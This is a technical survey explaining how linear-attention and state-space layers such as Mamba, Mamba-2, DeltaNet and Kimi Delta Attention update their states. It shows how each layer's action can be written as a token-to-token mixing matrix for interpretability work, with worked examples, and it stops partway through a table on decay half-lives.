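# Interpretability of linear-attention and state-space sequence models

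## What linear-attention and state-space layers compute

Linear-attention and state-space layers are neural-network layers that process a sequence one element at a time and store what they keep from earlier elements in a fixed-size memory. Language models use them in place of, or alongside, the attention layers of the transformer, the dominant language-model architecture. Interpretability research studies how a trained network's internal quantities produce its outputs. Most of its methods for language models were developed on transformers, where an attention layer keeps a separate record of every earlier token (a word or a piece of one) and gives each record an explicit weight. Linear-attention and state-space layers don't keep these separate records, so some of those methods must be rederived and others replaced.

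Researchers call the fixed-size memory the *state*. At each token, the layer multiplies the old state by one quantity, adds another, and reads an output from the result. Linear-attention and state-space layers are therefore recurrent, like the older LSTM networks, but they update their state linearly, whereas an LSTM feeds its state back through nonlinear functions at every step. Most of the exact analysis of these newer layers depends on this linearity.

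### Softmax attention and its growing cache

An attention layer computes three vectors from each token's representation: a query q, a key k and a value v. To produce the output at position t, it takes the dot product of the query qₜ with every key up to that position, turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and averages the values with those weights:

oₜ = Σᵢ wₜᵢ vᵢ, where wₜᵢ = exp(qₜᵀkᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜᵀkⱼ/√d)

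Both sums run over positions 1 to t, and d is the length of a key. The softmax turns scores into weights. A layer runs several of these computations, called *heads*, in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values.

Every new query needs all the earlier keys and values, so the model stores them in a key-value cache. The number of query-key comparisons needed to process a prompt grows with the square of its length, and the cache grows with every token the model reads or writes (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*).

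### Linear attention as a running sum

The exponential is what forces the layer to keep the keys apart, because it locks each query-key pair inside a nonlinear function. Linear attention drops it. In the original version of 2020, a function φ transforms queries and keys separately, and the weight is the plain dot product φ(qₜ)ᵀφ(kᵢ). With φ folded into q and k, the sum rearranges:

Σᵢ (qₜᵀkᵢ) vᵢᵀ = qₜᵀ (Σᵢ kᵢvᵢᵀ)

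The bracket on the right no longer contains the query. Each term kᵢvᵢᵀ is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of the key times the b-th number of the value. The layer can add up these matrices as the tokens arrive and discard the tokens themselves:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ, oₜᵀ = qₜᵀSₜ

*Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) describes the same step for a whole sequence as a change in the order of multiplication, from (QKᵀ)V to Q(KᵀV), where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens. Because each token may draw only on earlier tokens, KᵀV becomes the running sum above. The 2020 version also keeps a running sum of the keys and divides by it so the weights sum to one. Many later layers leave out this division and normalise the output instead.

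When keys and values have 128 numbers each, a softmax head adds 256 numbers to its cache per token. A linear-attention head instead stores the matrix S, which has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries however long the text is. The softmax cache reaches that size after 64 tokens, so linear attention stores less for any longer text.

The drawback is that the layer cannot always retrieve a stored value exactly. Suppose that all keys have length one and the query equals an earlier key kⱼ. The output is then vⱼ plus, for every other token i, the value vᵢ multiplied by the overlap kⱼᵀkᵢ. If the keys are mutually orthogonal, the overlaps are zero and the layer returns vⱼ exactly. But a 128-dimensional space can hold at most 128 mutually orthogonal directions, so in a text of more than 128 tokens some keys must overlap, and some lookups return a mixture of values. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026) describe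 a related limitation in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, which is that the plain sum adds every outer product and removes none.

### The general update and its main families

Later designs mostly change what happens to the old state before the new write. Qin, Shen and Zhong (2025), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Decay in Linear Attention*, put a wide range of them into one form:

Sₜ = AₜSₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ, oₜᵀ = qₜᵀSₜ

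At each step, the layer multiplies the old state by a *transition matrix* Aₜ, adds a write to get the new state, and reads the output from the state. The transition matrix determines what the layer keeps, erases or rotates. In plain linear attention it is the identity, which keeps everything. In most other layers it is either diagonal, so each row of the state shrinks at its own rate, or diagonal plus a low-rank matrix, which also lets the layer erase along a chosen direction.

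State-space models (SSMs) reach this form from control theory. They begin with a differential equation for a hidden state driven by an input signal, and convert it into steps of size Δ. For a single input channel x, the result is

hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ, yₜ = Cᵀhₜ

with a vector h as the state. The letters differ from those of attention but the roles match: B is the key, C is the query and x is the value. S4, the model that made such layers practical for long sequences, uses the same A, B and C at every position. Unrolling its recurrence gives an input at position i the weight CᵀAᵗ⁻ⁱB in the output at position t. That weight depends only on the distance t − i, so the whole layer is a convolution, a fixed filter that slides along the sequence. A token three places back counts equally whether it is a name or a comma.

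Mamba removed this restriction. It computes the step size Δₜ, the write vector Bₜ and the read vector Cₜ from the current token, which makes the layer *selective*. The matrix A stays fixed after training, but the layer's transition, exp(ΔₜA), varies with the step size. For a state entry with A = −1, a step of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old content, and a step of 3 keeps about 5%. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the step size also scales the write, so a large step forgets faster and gives the current token more weight, while a small step preserves the state and adds little to it.

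Mamba-2 simplifies the transition further, to a single number per head. Dao and Gu gave up a little expressive power for speed. The simpler form runs as ordinary matrix multiplication, which graphics processors have dedicated hardware for, and their implementation was two to eight times faster than Mamba's. It also connects state-space models to linear attention, because a Mamba-2 head is linear attention with a decay factor. RetNet uses the same update with a decay rate fixed in advance by training or design, while gated linear attention computes a separate decay for each key channel from the current token. In experiments with models of 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, Qin and colleagues found that separate decays generally beat a single one when both used the same formula, although a single decay sometimes did better under other formulas.

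Decay by itself is a blunt instrument, since it weakens an association without regard to whether the new token contradicts it. The *delta rule*, which DeltaNet uses, edits the state instead. The layer first reads what the state currently holds under the new key, kₜᵀSₜ₋₁. It subtracts this from the new value and writes the difference back under the same key, with a strength βₜ that usually lies between 0 and 1:

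Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜ(vₜᵀ − kₜᵀSₜ₋₁) = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

If a state holds the value "red" under a unit-length key and a later token writes "blue" under the same key, plain linear attention returns the sum of the two vectors for that key. Mamba-2 returns a scaled-down "red" plus "blue". DeltaNet returns "blue" alone when βₜ = 1 and the average of the two when βₜ = 0.5. DeltaNet's update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error between the value the state returns for kₜ and the value it should return.

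Gated DeltaNet adds Mamba-2's decay to this edit, and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) makes the decay separate for each key channel. Hatamizadeh and colleagues object that a single βₜ still controls both how much old content the layer erases and how much new content it writes. Their layer has a separate gate for each.

RWKV, a line of recurrent language models, has developed in much the same order. Its fifth version uses fixed decay rates per channel, its sixth computes them from the input, and its seventh adds an erasing step that can use a different key from the one used for writing. The table gives the core updates without normalisers and output gates, largely as Tan and colleagues and Hatamizadeh and colleagues write them. Dₜ is a diagonal matrix of decay rates, ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and in the last row uₜ is the erasing key and bₜ is its vector of strengths.

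| Layer | State update | Transition |
|---|---|---|
| S4 (time-invariant SSM) | hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ | Structured matrix, the same at every token |
| Mamba | hₜ = exp(ΔₜA)hₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜ | Diagonal, varies with the input |
| Linear attention | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ | Identity |
| RetNet | Sₜ = αSₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ | One fixed decay per head |
| Mamba-2 | Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ | One decay per head, varies with the input |
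| Gated linear attention, RWKV-6 | Sₜ = DₜSₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ | One decay per key channel, varies with the input |
| DeltaNet | Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ | Erases along the current key |
| Gated DeltaNet | Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ | Scalar decay and erasure |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)DₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ | Decay per channel, then erasure |
| RWKV-7 | Sₜ = (Dₜ − (bₜ⊙uₜ)uₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ | Decay per channel, erasure along a separate key |

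Mamba-3 departs slightly from this pattern. Its state update rotates the state as well as decaying it, and each step also mixes in the previous token's write. Lahoti and colleagues added the rotations because successive simplifications, from S4's complex-valued matrices to Mamba's real diagonal and Mamba-2's single number, had reduced the layers' ability to track a changing condition.

The update is linear in the state and in the values, but in every selective layer the decay rates, keys and queries are nonlinear functions of the input, so they change when a token changes. For a given text, however, an analyst can hold them fixed and write the layer's whole action as a table of token-to-token weights, called its mixing matrix.

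### The block around the recurrence

Every model combines the recurrence with other operations. In a typical block, a linear map projects each token's vector to the inputs of the recurrence. A short convolution then mixes each channel's current value with its values at the previous few tokens, usually over a window of four tokens including the current one. In Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, this convolution acts on the inputs before they enter the recurrence. Lahoti and colleagues found that Mamba-3 can replace the convolution with its two-token write and learned offsets on B and C, although researchers had long suspected that recurrent models needed it.

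After the recurrence, the block applies a gate. It computes a second vector from the same token and multiplies the recurrence's output by it, entry by entry, so that it can suppress some channels and pass others. A normalisation step rescales the result to a standard size. In the test architecture of Qin and colleagues, the gate uses a sigmoid, a function with values between 0 and 1, and the normalisation divides by the root mean square of the entries. A final linear map returns the vector to its original width, and a residual connection adds it to the vector that entered the block. Many models follow this with a channel mixer, a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately.

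At each token position, a single vector called the *residual stream* passes through the network. Each block takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it. Recurrent and attention layers do this in the same way, so a model can contain both.

### Which current models use these layers

Most of the large released models with recurrent layers are hybrids that interleave those layers with softmax-attention layers, which keep precise access to individual tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from February 2026, has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer. According to Sci-Tech Today's *Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Drops a 397-Billion-Parameter Bomb on the Open-Weight AI Race*, the 397-billion-parameter version repeats this pattern 15 times, which makes 45 recurrent layers and 15 attention layers. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and its successor Nemotron 3 combine Mamba-type layers with attention,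 as does IBM's Granite 4.0-H, which uses Mamba-2. Moonshot AI introduced KDA in Kimi Linear in 2025.

Larger models have followed. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and three KDA layers for each attention layer, and Moonshot AI has published its weights, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models, released in August 2026, again use Gated DeltaNet in three layers out of four. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, released the same month, has 34 KDA layers and 11 layers of sparse attention, which applies the softmax to a selected subset of tokens. The Allen Institute for AI has since released Olmicro, a family of small open hybrid models. Local Model Watch's *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026), posted on 1 December, lists them under Gated DeltaNet.

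Estimates of how common such models have become differ, but Tan and colleagues provide a usable catalogue of 59 releases up to 22 September 2026. By a count from their table, recurrent layers appear in none of the six entries from 2022 and 2023, six of the 25 classifiable entries from 2024 and 2025, and nine of the 27 from 2026. The catalogue is hand-picked, so these proportions are not market shares. It contains no attention-free models. MiniMax used linear attention in seven of every eight layers in MiniMax-01 and M1, then returned to softmax attention in every layer of M2.

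### Why a compressed past needs its own methods

How much a fixed state can hold is a question about *rank*, the number of independent directions in a matrix. Compare two small ones:

| | Matrix | Applied to (x, y) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) | (x + 2y) × (1, 2) | 1 |
| I | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (x, y) | 2 |

The second row of M is twice the first, so M has only one independent direction. It sends both (2, 0) and (0, 1) to (2, 4), so the input cannot be recovered from the output. The identity I loses no information. An outer product kvᵀ always has rank 1, as M does because it is the outer product of (1, 2) with itself. A sum of outer products has at most as many independent directions as it has terms. Its rank also cannot exceed the length of the keys, so the state of a head with 128-number keys has rank at most 128, even after a hundred thousand tokens have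 written to it.

In a softmax layer, a researcher can compute the weight between any two tokens from the cached keys, or delete one token's key and value and see what changes. A recurrent layer compresses past tokens into a shared state, so it has no attention map to inspect and no entry in the state belongs to a single token. This compression also makes these models weaker at recalling exact details from long texts, and it complicates *activation patching*, which replaces an internal activation in one run of a model with the corresponding one from another run to test its effect. In a transformer, a researcher can patch one cached value to change what the layer holds about one position, but patching a recurrent state replaces the layer's summary of the entire past.

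The layer computes a transition, key, value and query at every token. From these, an analyst can still calculate the coefficients that specify exactly how much each earlier value contributed to each output of the recurrence.

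## Writing a recurrent layer as a token-to-token matrix

Every step of a linear-attention or state-space layer is linear in the state, so each token's write passes through later steps independently of the rest of the state. An analyst can follow one write forward and read it out at a later position to get a single number, the weight of the earlier token's value in the later output. These numbers for all pairs of tokens form the layer's mixing matrix.

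### Unrolling the recurrence

Start with an empty state. Token 1 writes k₁v₁ᵀ. Token 2 multiplies this by its transition matrix A₂ and adds its own write, and token 3 does the same with A₃:

S₁ = k₁v₁ᵀ

S₂ = A₂k₁v₁ᵀ + k₂v₂ᵀ

S₃ = A₃A₂k₁v₁ᵀ + A₃k₂v₂ᵀ + k₃v₃ᵀ

Each write picks up the transitions of all later tokens and none from its own token or earlier ones. To get the output at position i, the layer multiplies the state by qᵢᵀ, which turns everything in front of vⱼᵀ into a number:

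Mᵢⱼ = qᵢᵀ (AᵢAᵢ₋₁ ⋯ Aⱼ₊₁) kⱼ for j ≤ i, and Mᵢⱼ = 0 for j > i

The entry Mᵢⱼ is the read at i, times the product of the transitions from j + 1 to i, times the write at j. On the diagonal there are no transitions to multiply, so the entry is qᵢᵀkᵢ. With the values stacked in V and the outputs in O, the recurrence becomes O = MV. State-space models have the same formula in different notation, Cᵢᵀ(Aᵢ ⋯ Aⱼ₊₁)Bⱼ, which Dao and Gu derive for any such model.

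*State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II*, a blog post on the theory behind Mamba-2, points out that an LSTM has no matrix of this kind. The LSTM updates its state nonlinearly, and a nonlinear function of a sum generally does not equal the sum of the function applied to each part, so the tokens' contributions cannot be separated.

The matrix and the recurrence compute the same function, so the matrix is exact. However, standard software rarely forms the whole matrix. Training code usually splits the text into chunks of 64 or 128 tokens, computes a small matrix inside each chunk, and passes a state from one chunk to the next. An analyst therefore has to record the queries, keys and transitions and build M from them. To test the code, the analyst can check that multiplying M by the recorded values reproduces the output of the recurrence up to rounding error.

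The matrix of a selective layer is *frozen*, meaning it uses the values that the queries, keys and transitions took on one particular text. A softmax attention map has the same limitation, since its weights also come from queries and keys that change with the text.

### A four-token example

With a state of size 1, every quantity is a plain number. Suppose a layer computes these coefficients for a text of four tokens:

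| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition into the token | none needed | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Write | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Read | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The weight of token 1 in output 4 is the read at 4, times the three transitions, times the write at 1: 2 × (1.0 × 0.5 × 0.9) × 1 = 0.9. The other entries follow in the same way:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
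|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | | | |
| Output 2 | 0.9 | 0 | | |
| Output 3 | 0.45 | 0 | 2 | |
| Output 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The column for token 2 contains only zeros because the layer never wrote its value. In the last row, token 3 has the largest weight because the layer wrote its value at double strength, kept all of it through the next transition, and read it at double strength. Token 1's weight falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and rises to 0.9 again, although the layer didn't write its value again. The rise comes entirely from the stronger read at token 4.

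A token's contribution is its weight times its input, so the token with the largest weight may not contribute the most. If the four inputs are 10, 7, 1 and 3, the last output is 0.9 × 10 + 0 × 7 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 19. The recurrence gives the same output, with states of 10, 9, 6.5 and 9.5 and a final read of 2. Token 3 has the largest weight but adds only 4, while token 1 adds 9.

Token 2 also affected the outputs in a way that its column of zeros does not show. In a selective layer, its content set the transition of 0.9 that scaled token 1's write. A different word in that position might have produced a transition of 0 and removed token 1 from every later output. The zeros mean only that changing token 2's value while holding the coefficients fixed would not change the outputs.

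### Time-invariant layers give a fixed filter

In S4 and other time-invariant state-space models, the product of transitions is a power of one matrix, so the entry reduces to the convolution weight CᵀAⁱ⁻ʲB. M is therefore a Toeplitz matrix, meaning that each diagonal holds a single repeated number. With A = 0.5 and B = C = 1, the first three rows are (1), (0.5, 1) and (0.25, 0.5, 1) for any input text.

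A matrix that is the same for every input needs to be computed only once, but it cannot show why the layer treats one sentence differently from another. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, use this property to classify earlier state-space layers. S4 and its close relatives DSS and S5 mix tokens in a fixed pattern. GSS adds a gate computed from the input, but the gate multiplies each position separately. It can rescale a whole row of the matrix but, unlike a selective layer, cannot change how that row divides its weight among earlier tokens.

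S5's state takes in all channels together, so the formula gives a small channel-by-channel matrix for every pair of tokens. In the layers of most current language models, each entry is a single number because the transitions act on the key side of the state and treat the value channels separately.

### Mamba has one matrix per channel

Mamba runs a separate recurrence for each of its D channels, each with a state of N numbers. The channels share the write and read vectors B and C, but each has its own A and step size Δ. Each channel therefore has its own transition, and so its own mixing matrix.

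Because A is diagonal, the N entries of a channel's state never interact, and the analyst can unroll each one separately. Every transition is exp(ΔₜA), and a product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum, so the channel's weight is

Mᵢⱼ = Σₙ Cᵢ[n] · exp(A[n] · (Δⱼ₊₁ + ⋯ + Δᵢ)) · Δⱼ Bⱼ[n]

with n running over the N state entries. A belongs inside the exponential. Ali and colleagues have it there in one line of their derivation, but in the next they close the bracket too early and leave A outside.

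Each term of the sum is a token-to-token matrix, so a channel's matrix is the sum of N matrices, one for each state entry. A value near zero in the channel's matrix may mean that no state entry carries anything from token j to output i, or that two state entries carry large amounts that cancel. The output is the same in both cases, but intervening on a single state entry would have very different effects.

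Ali and colleagues compare this number of matrices with a transformer's. A layer of Vision-Mamba-Tiny, a small image model, has 384 channels, while a layer of the comparable transformer DeiT-Tiny has three attention heads. They count the inner matrices and conclude that a Mamba layer has DN/H, or roughly 100N, times as many matrices as a transformer layer, where H is the number of heads. With N = 16, that would be 6,144 matrices against three. This count overstates how much the matrices differ, because the layer sums each channel's N inner matrices before anything else uses them, and all channels use the same B and C. A Mamba channel also applies its matrix to a single number per token, while a transformer head applies its matrix to a whole vector of values.

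### Query, key and history

Ali and colleagues call these matrices *hidden attention* and rewrite them to look more like the familiar kind. Mamba computes its step size by passing a linear function of the token through the softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), which is close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large positive z. They replace it with the ReLU function, which is exactly zero for negative z and exactly z otherwise. The weight then has three factors:

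Mᵢⱼ ≈ Q̃ᵢ H̃ᵢⱼ K̃ⱼ

The query Q̃ᵢ is the read vector of token i. The key K̃ⱼ is the write vector of token j multiplied by its step size. The history term H̃ᵢⱼ is exp(A · ΣΔ), where the sum runs over tokens j+1 to i with a positive step size. In this simplified picture, a token with a negative z writes nothing and leaves the old state unchanged.

That reading is useful for intuition but less reliable for calculation. At z = −3 the true step size is about 0.05, which is negligible for one token. Over 100 such tokens the steps add up to nearly 5, and a state entry with A = −1 keeps less than 1% of its content, whereas under the simplified formula it would keep all of it. The exact weights are no harder to compute, so there is little reason to use the approximation for measurements.

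Softmax attention has no counterpart to the history term. Its score for a pair of tokens depends only on those two tokens, and the tokens between them can affect only the shared denominator. A task from the paper shows the difference. Given a string of zeros and ones, the layer must output the length of the current run of ones, so 1, 0, 1, 1 gives 1, 0, 1, 2. A one-number recurrence solves this if its transition equals the current input and its write and read are always 1. For this string, the rows of its matrix are (1), (0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 1). The zero at position 2 sets token 1's weight to zero in rows 2 to 4 and doesn't affect the other weights.

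Ali and colleagues prove that a softmax head working on single numbers cannot solve this task for strings of more than two tokens. They also claim that one Mamba channel can express any function a single transformer head can. Their argument for this second claim is weaker, because it drops the softmax from the transformer head on the ground that the softmax only normalises. But as *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II* notes, writing the softmax as a plain product of queries and keys requires infinitely long vectors, which no fixed-size state can hold. The result that Mamba can solve the task is also idealised, because exp(ΔA) can approach zero but never reach it, so a real Mamba channel could only approximate the reset.

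### Mamba-2 multiplies a decay mask by query-key scores

Mamba-2's transition is a single number αₜ per head. Numbers can move freely through a matrix product, so the entry splits into two factors:

Mᵢⱼ = (αᵢ ⋯ αⱼ₊₁) · (qᵢᵀkⱼ)

The second factor is the ordinary query-key score of linear attention. The first forms a lower-triangular matrix L, which for four tokens is

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
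|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | | | |
| Output 2 | α₂ | 1 | | |
| Output 3 | α₃α₂ | α₃ | 1 | |
| Output 4 | α₄α₃α₂ | α₄α₃ | α₄ | 1 |

The mixing matrix is L ∘ QKᵀ, where ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. In plain linear attention, L has ones on and below the diagonal. In RetNet, those entries are powers of a fixed decay, so L is Toeplitz even though the full mixing matrix is not. Dao and Gu describe Mamba-2's L as a data-dependent positional mask that replaces the positional embeddings transformers use to mark word order. Separating L from QKᵀ lets an analyst tell whether a weight is low because the query doesn't match the key or because the content has decayed.

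All the value channels of a Mamba-2 head, typically 64 or 128, share one token-to-token matrix. This makes Mamba-2 much easier to inspect than Mamba, and more like a transformer.

Dao and Gu's code computes L by adding up the logarithms of the decays αₜ, subtracting one running sum from another, and taking the exponential. Storing the running products γₜ = α₁ ⋯ αₜ and dividing γᵢ by γⱼ is simpler but can fail numerically. With a constant decay of 0.9, γₜ drops below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent within about 1,000 tokens, and the division breaks down.

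In gated linear attention and RWKV-6, the decay differs by channel, so it can no longer be factored out of the product as a single scalar. The entry becomes qᵢᵀ(Dᵢ ⋯ Dⱼ₊₁)kⱼ, a sum over key channels that have each decayed by a different amount. Each head still has only one matrix because all its value channels share the same transition. RWKV-6 reads the state before adding the current write, so its product of transitions stops at i − 1, and the current token gets a separately learned weight on the diagonal. Mamba and S4 also have a diagonal correction because they add the current input, multiplied by a learned constant, directly to the output.

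### DeltaNet needs an inverse

In DeltaNet the transitions are matrices of the form I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ. The entry formula still applies, with the write strength βⱼ included:

Mᵢⱼ = βⱼ qᵢᵀ (I − βᵢkᵢkᵢᵀ) ⋯ (I − βⱼ₊₁kⱼ₊₁kⱼ₊₁ᵀ) kⱼ

A more compact form comes from a derivation by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*. Write the delta rule's net change at token t as eₜ = βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ). The state is then a plain sum of outer products, exactly as in linear attention, except that eₜ stands where the value vₜ would be. Substituting this sum for Sₜ₋₁ gives

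eₜ = βₜ(vₜ − Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ₜ₎ (kᵢᵀkₜ) eᵢ)

so each net change is the new value minus whatever earlier changes overlap with its key. Stack the net changes as the rows of E, and let G be the strictly lower part of diag(β)KKᵀ, meaning the entries below the diagonal with everything else set to zero. All the equations together read E = diag(β)V − GE. Solving for E, and then reading it out as linear attention would, gives

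M = (mask ∘ QKᵀ)(I + G)⁻¹ diag(β)

where the mask has ones on and below the diagonal. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) and *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) use the same inverse inside each chunk. It always exists, because I + G has ones on its diagonal and zeros above it. When Yang and colleagues give the weight entry by entry they leave out βⱼ, although their matrix formula contains it. Anyone who codes the entry formula as printed will get columns of the wrong size.

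The inverse equals the series I − G + G² − G³ + …, which is finite because each multiplication by G moves at least one token further back. The first term gives token j's direct weight, as in linear attention. The second subtracts what later tokens removed when they wrote under overlapping keys. The third adds back the part of those removals that still later tokens undid.

A two-token example shows the erasure. Suppose both tokens have the same unit-length key, both queries equal that key, and β = 1. Then every query-key score is 1.

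| | Linear attention | DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | (1) | (1) |
| Output 2 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

In DeltaNet, the only nonzero entry in G is a 1 in its second row, and the inverse has −1 in the same place. Multiplying by the scores gives the first value a weight of 1 − 1 = 0, so the second write has erased the first. A query-key map alone would not show this erasure, because it would give both values equal weight.

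Yang and colleagues suggest that DeltaNet's matrix M could help interpretability research, but they avoid it in training because computing the inverse takes time that grows with the cube of the text length. An analyst can often avoid the inverse by computing each row of M separately, carrying the query qᵢ backwards through the text. At each token j, the weight is βⱼ times the query's overlap with kⱼ. The query is then multiplied by that token's transition before moving to token j − 1. Each step takes a number of operations proportional to the key length d, so for a text of T tokens, one row takes on the order of Td operations and the full matrix T²d, instead of T³. With 4,096 tokens and keys of 128 numbers, this is 32 times fewer operations, ignoring constant factors, although the backward steps must run in order.

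This procedure also gives a second way to picture erasure. If β = 1 and keys have unit length, the query loses its whole component along kⱼ as it passes token j. If token j − 1 wrote under the same key, the query then has zero overlap with that key.

### The same construction for newer layers

*Log-Linear Attention* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) writes most of these layers as an attention-like matrix multiplied entry by entry by a lower-triangular mask. Gated DeltaNet fits this form because its transition is DeltaNet's times a single number, so its matrix is DeltaNet's matrix multiplied entry by entry by Mamba-2's mask L. The paper also changes the mask to design new layers. Its log-linear version groups past tokens into blocks that grow with distance, keeps a separate state for each block, and gives each block its own weight at every output. The number of states then grows with the logarithm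 of the text length.

Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) does not split this way, because changing the order of its separate decay rates and its erasures changes the result. Both the scores and the overlaps between keys have to include the decay, and then the inverse works as before. Hatamizadeh and colleagues do this for Gated DeltaNet-2 by scaling the keys with the accumulated decay. Their write gate acts on the value channels, so the analyst can apply it to the values first and keep one matrix per head.

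In Mamba-3, each value enters the state twice, once at its own token and once at the next. Adding the two contributions gives the formula in the last row of the table, where λₜ is the share of the step that goes to the current token and tildes mark rotated queries and keys. An earlier token's weight therefore depends partly on the step size of the token right after it.

| Layer | Weight of token j in output i | One matrix for each |
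|---|---|---|
| S4 | CᵀAⁱ⁻ʲB | Channel, the same for all texts |
| Mamba | Σₙ Cᵢ[n] exp(A[n](Δⱼ₊₁ + ⋯ + Δᵢ)) ΔⱼBⱼ[n] | Channel |
| Linear attention | qᵢᵀkⱼ | Head |
| RetNet | αⁱ⁻ʲ qᵢᵀkⱼ | Head |
| Mamba-2 | (αᵢ ⋯ αⱼ₊₁) qᵢᵀkⱼ | Head |
| Gated linear attention | qᵢᵀ(Dᵢ ⋯ Dⱼ₊₁)kⱼ | Head |
| DeltaNet | βⱼqᵢᵀ(I − βᵢkᵢkᵢᵀ) ⋯ (I − βⱼ₊₁kⱼ₊₁kⱼ₊₁ᵀ)kⱼ | Head |
| Gated DeltaNet | DeltaNet's weight × (αᵢ ⋯ αⱼ₊₁) | Head |
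| KDA | βⱼqᵢᵀ(I − βᵢkᵢkᵢᵀ)Dᵢ ⋯ (I − βⱼ₊₁kⱼ₊₁kⱼ₊₁ᵀ)Dⱼ₊₁kⱼ | Head |
| Mamba-3, for j < i | (αᵢ ⋯ αⱼ₊₁)(λⱼΔⱼ + (1 − λⱼ₊₁)Δⱼ₊₁) q̃ᵢᵀk̃ⱼ | Head |

### How the matrix differs from a softmax attention map

Unlike softmax weights, the weights of a recurrent layer can be negative. In most layers, a negative weight means that the query and key point in opposing directions, but DeltaNet can produce one even when all its scores are positive. For example, if β = 1, the query overlaps the first key by 0.1 and the second by 0.8, and the two keys overlap by 0.5, then the first value's weight is 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.3. The layer subtracted half of the first value when it wrote the second, and a query close to the second key retrieves that subtraction. *Gated Delta Networks* mentions a variant in which β can go up to 2, which lets a single write reverse the sign of old content rather than only erase it.

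The rows also need not sum to one. In the four-token example they sum to 1, 0.9, 2.45 and 6.9. A recurrent layer can therefore return almost nothing when no earlier token is relevant, whereas a softmax head must assign weights that sum to one. Dao and Gu cite the "attention sink", a token on which softmax heads concentrate weight, as one of the problems that dropping the softmax may address. The rows do sum to one in the 2020 version of linear attention because it includes a normalising division, which Yang and colleagues describe as a possible source of numerical instability.

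Dividing each row by its sum, to make the matrix look like an ordinary attention map, can greatly inflate the entries when their signs are mixed. For example, the row (1, −0.9) becomes (10, −9). Taking absolute values first prevents this but hides whether a token adds to the output or subtracts from it.

The overall size of the weights depends partly on convention. Doubling every key in a linear-attention head and halving every value leaves the output unchanged but doubles every entry of the matrix. Similarly, DeltaNet's βⱼ can go into either the matrix or the value. Comparing two heads by their largest weights therefore means little unless the comparison also accounts for the size of the values.

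With the layer's inputs held fixed, the recurrent weight Mᵢⱼ does not depend on tokens before j, because its formula contains only the write at j, the transitions after it, and the read at i. In this respect it is simpler than a softmax weight, since adding an earlier token to a softmax map lowers every other weight in the row.

### What the published maps show

Ali and colleagues published hidden attention maps for language and image models, taken at 25%, 50% and 75% of each model's depth. For language, they used passages from the LAMBADA dataset to compare Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. For images, they compared Vision-Mamba-Tiny with DeiT-Tiny. They found the Mamba and transformer maps broadly alike, and reported that links between distant tokens appear in the deeper layers of both. The image maps also had bands at a regular offset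 from the diagonal. These bands connect each patch to the one directly below it, which is a fixed distance away in the sequence because the model reads patches row by row.

This is weak evidence for a trend with depth, because it consists of example maps from three layers per model, limited to the first 64 tokens, with no measurement of how far the weights reach on average. The maps show absolute values of the Mamba weights, rescaled to a common range, which removes their signs and true sizes. According to the paper, some columns look like diffuse attention in the rescaled images although their actual weights are small. The maps make it plausible that deeper Mamba layers connect more distant tokens, but a firmer claim would need average distances computed from the unscaled weights over many texts and all layers.

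Their maps for Vision Mamba rest on more data, since they are averaged over a whole test set. The model predicts an image's label from a classification token, and the patches nearest to that token in the sequence had the most influence on it. This held in two versions of the model that place the token at different positions, so the pattern cannot come only from objects tending to be in the middle of the picture.

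## Multiplying state transitions along the sequence

The weight of token j in output i contains the product AᵢAᵢ₋₁ ⋯ Aⱼ₊₁, which has one transition matrix for each token from j+1 to i. The product has few factors when the two tokens are close together, and the query and key largely determine the weight. Over long distances, it has hundreds or thousands of factors and determines whether anything written at j still reaches output i, and in what form.

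### Decay and half-lives

When the transition is a single number α, the product over n tokens is αⁿ. The half-life, the number of tokens after which half of the written content remains, is ln 0.5 / ln α.

| Decay per token | Half-life in tokens | Share left after 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
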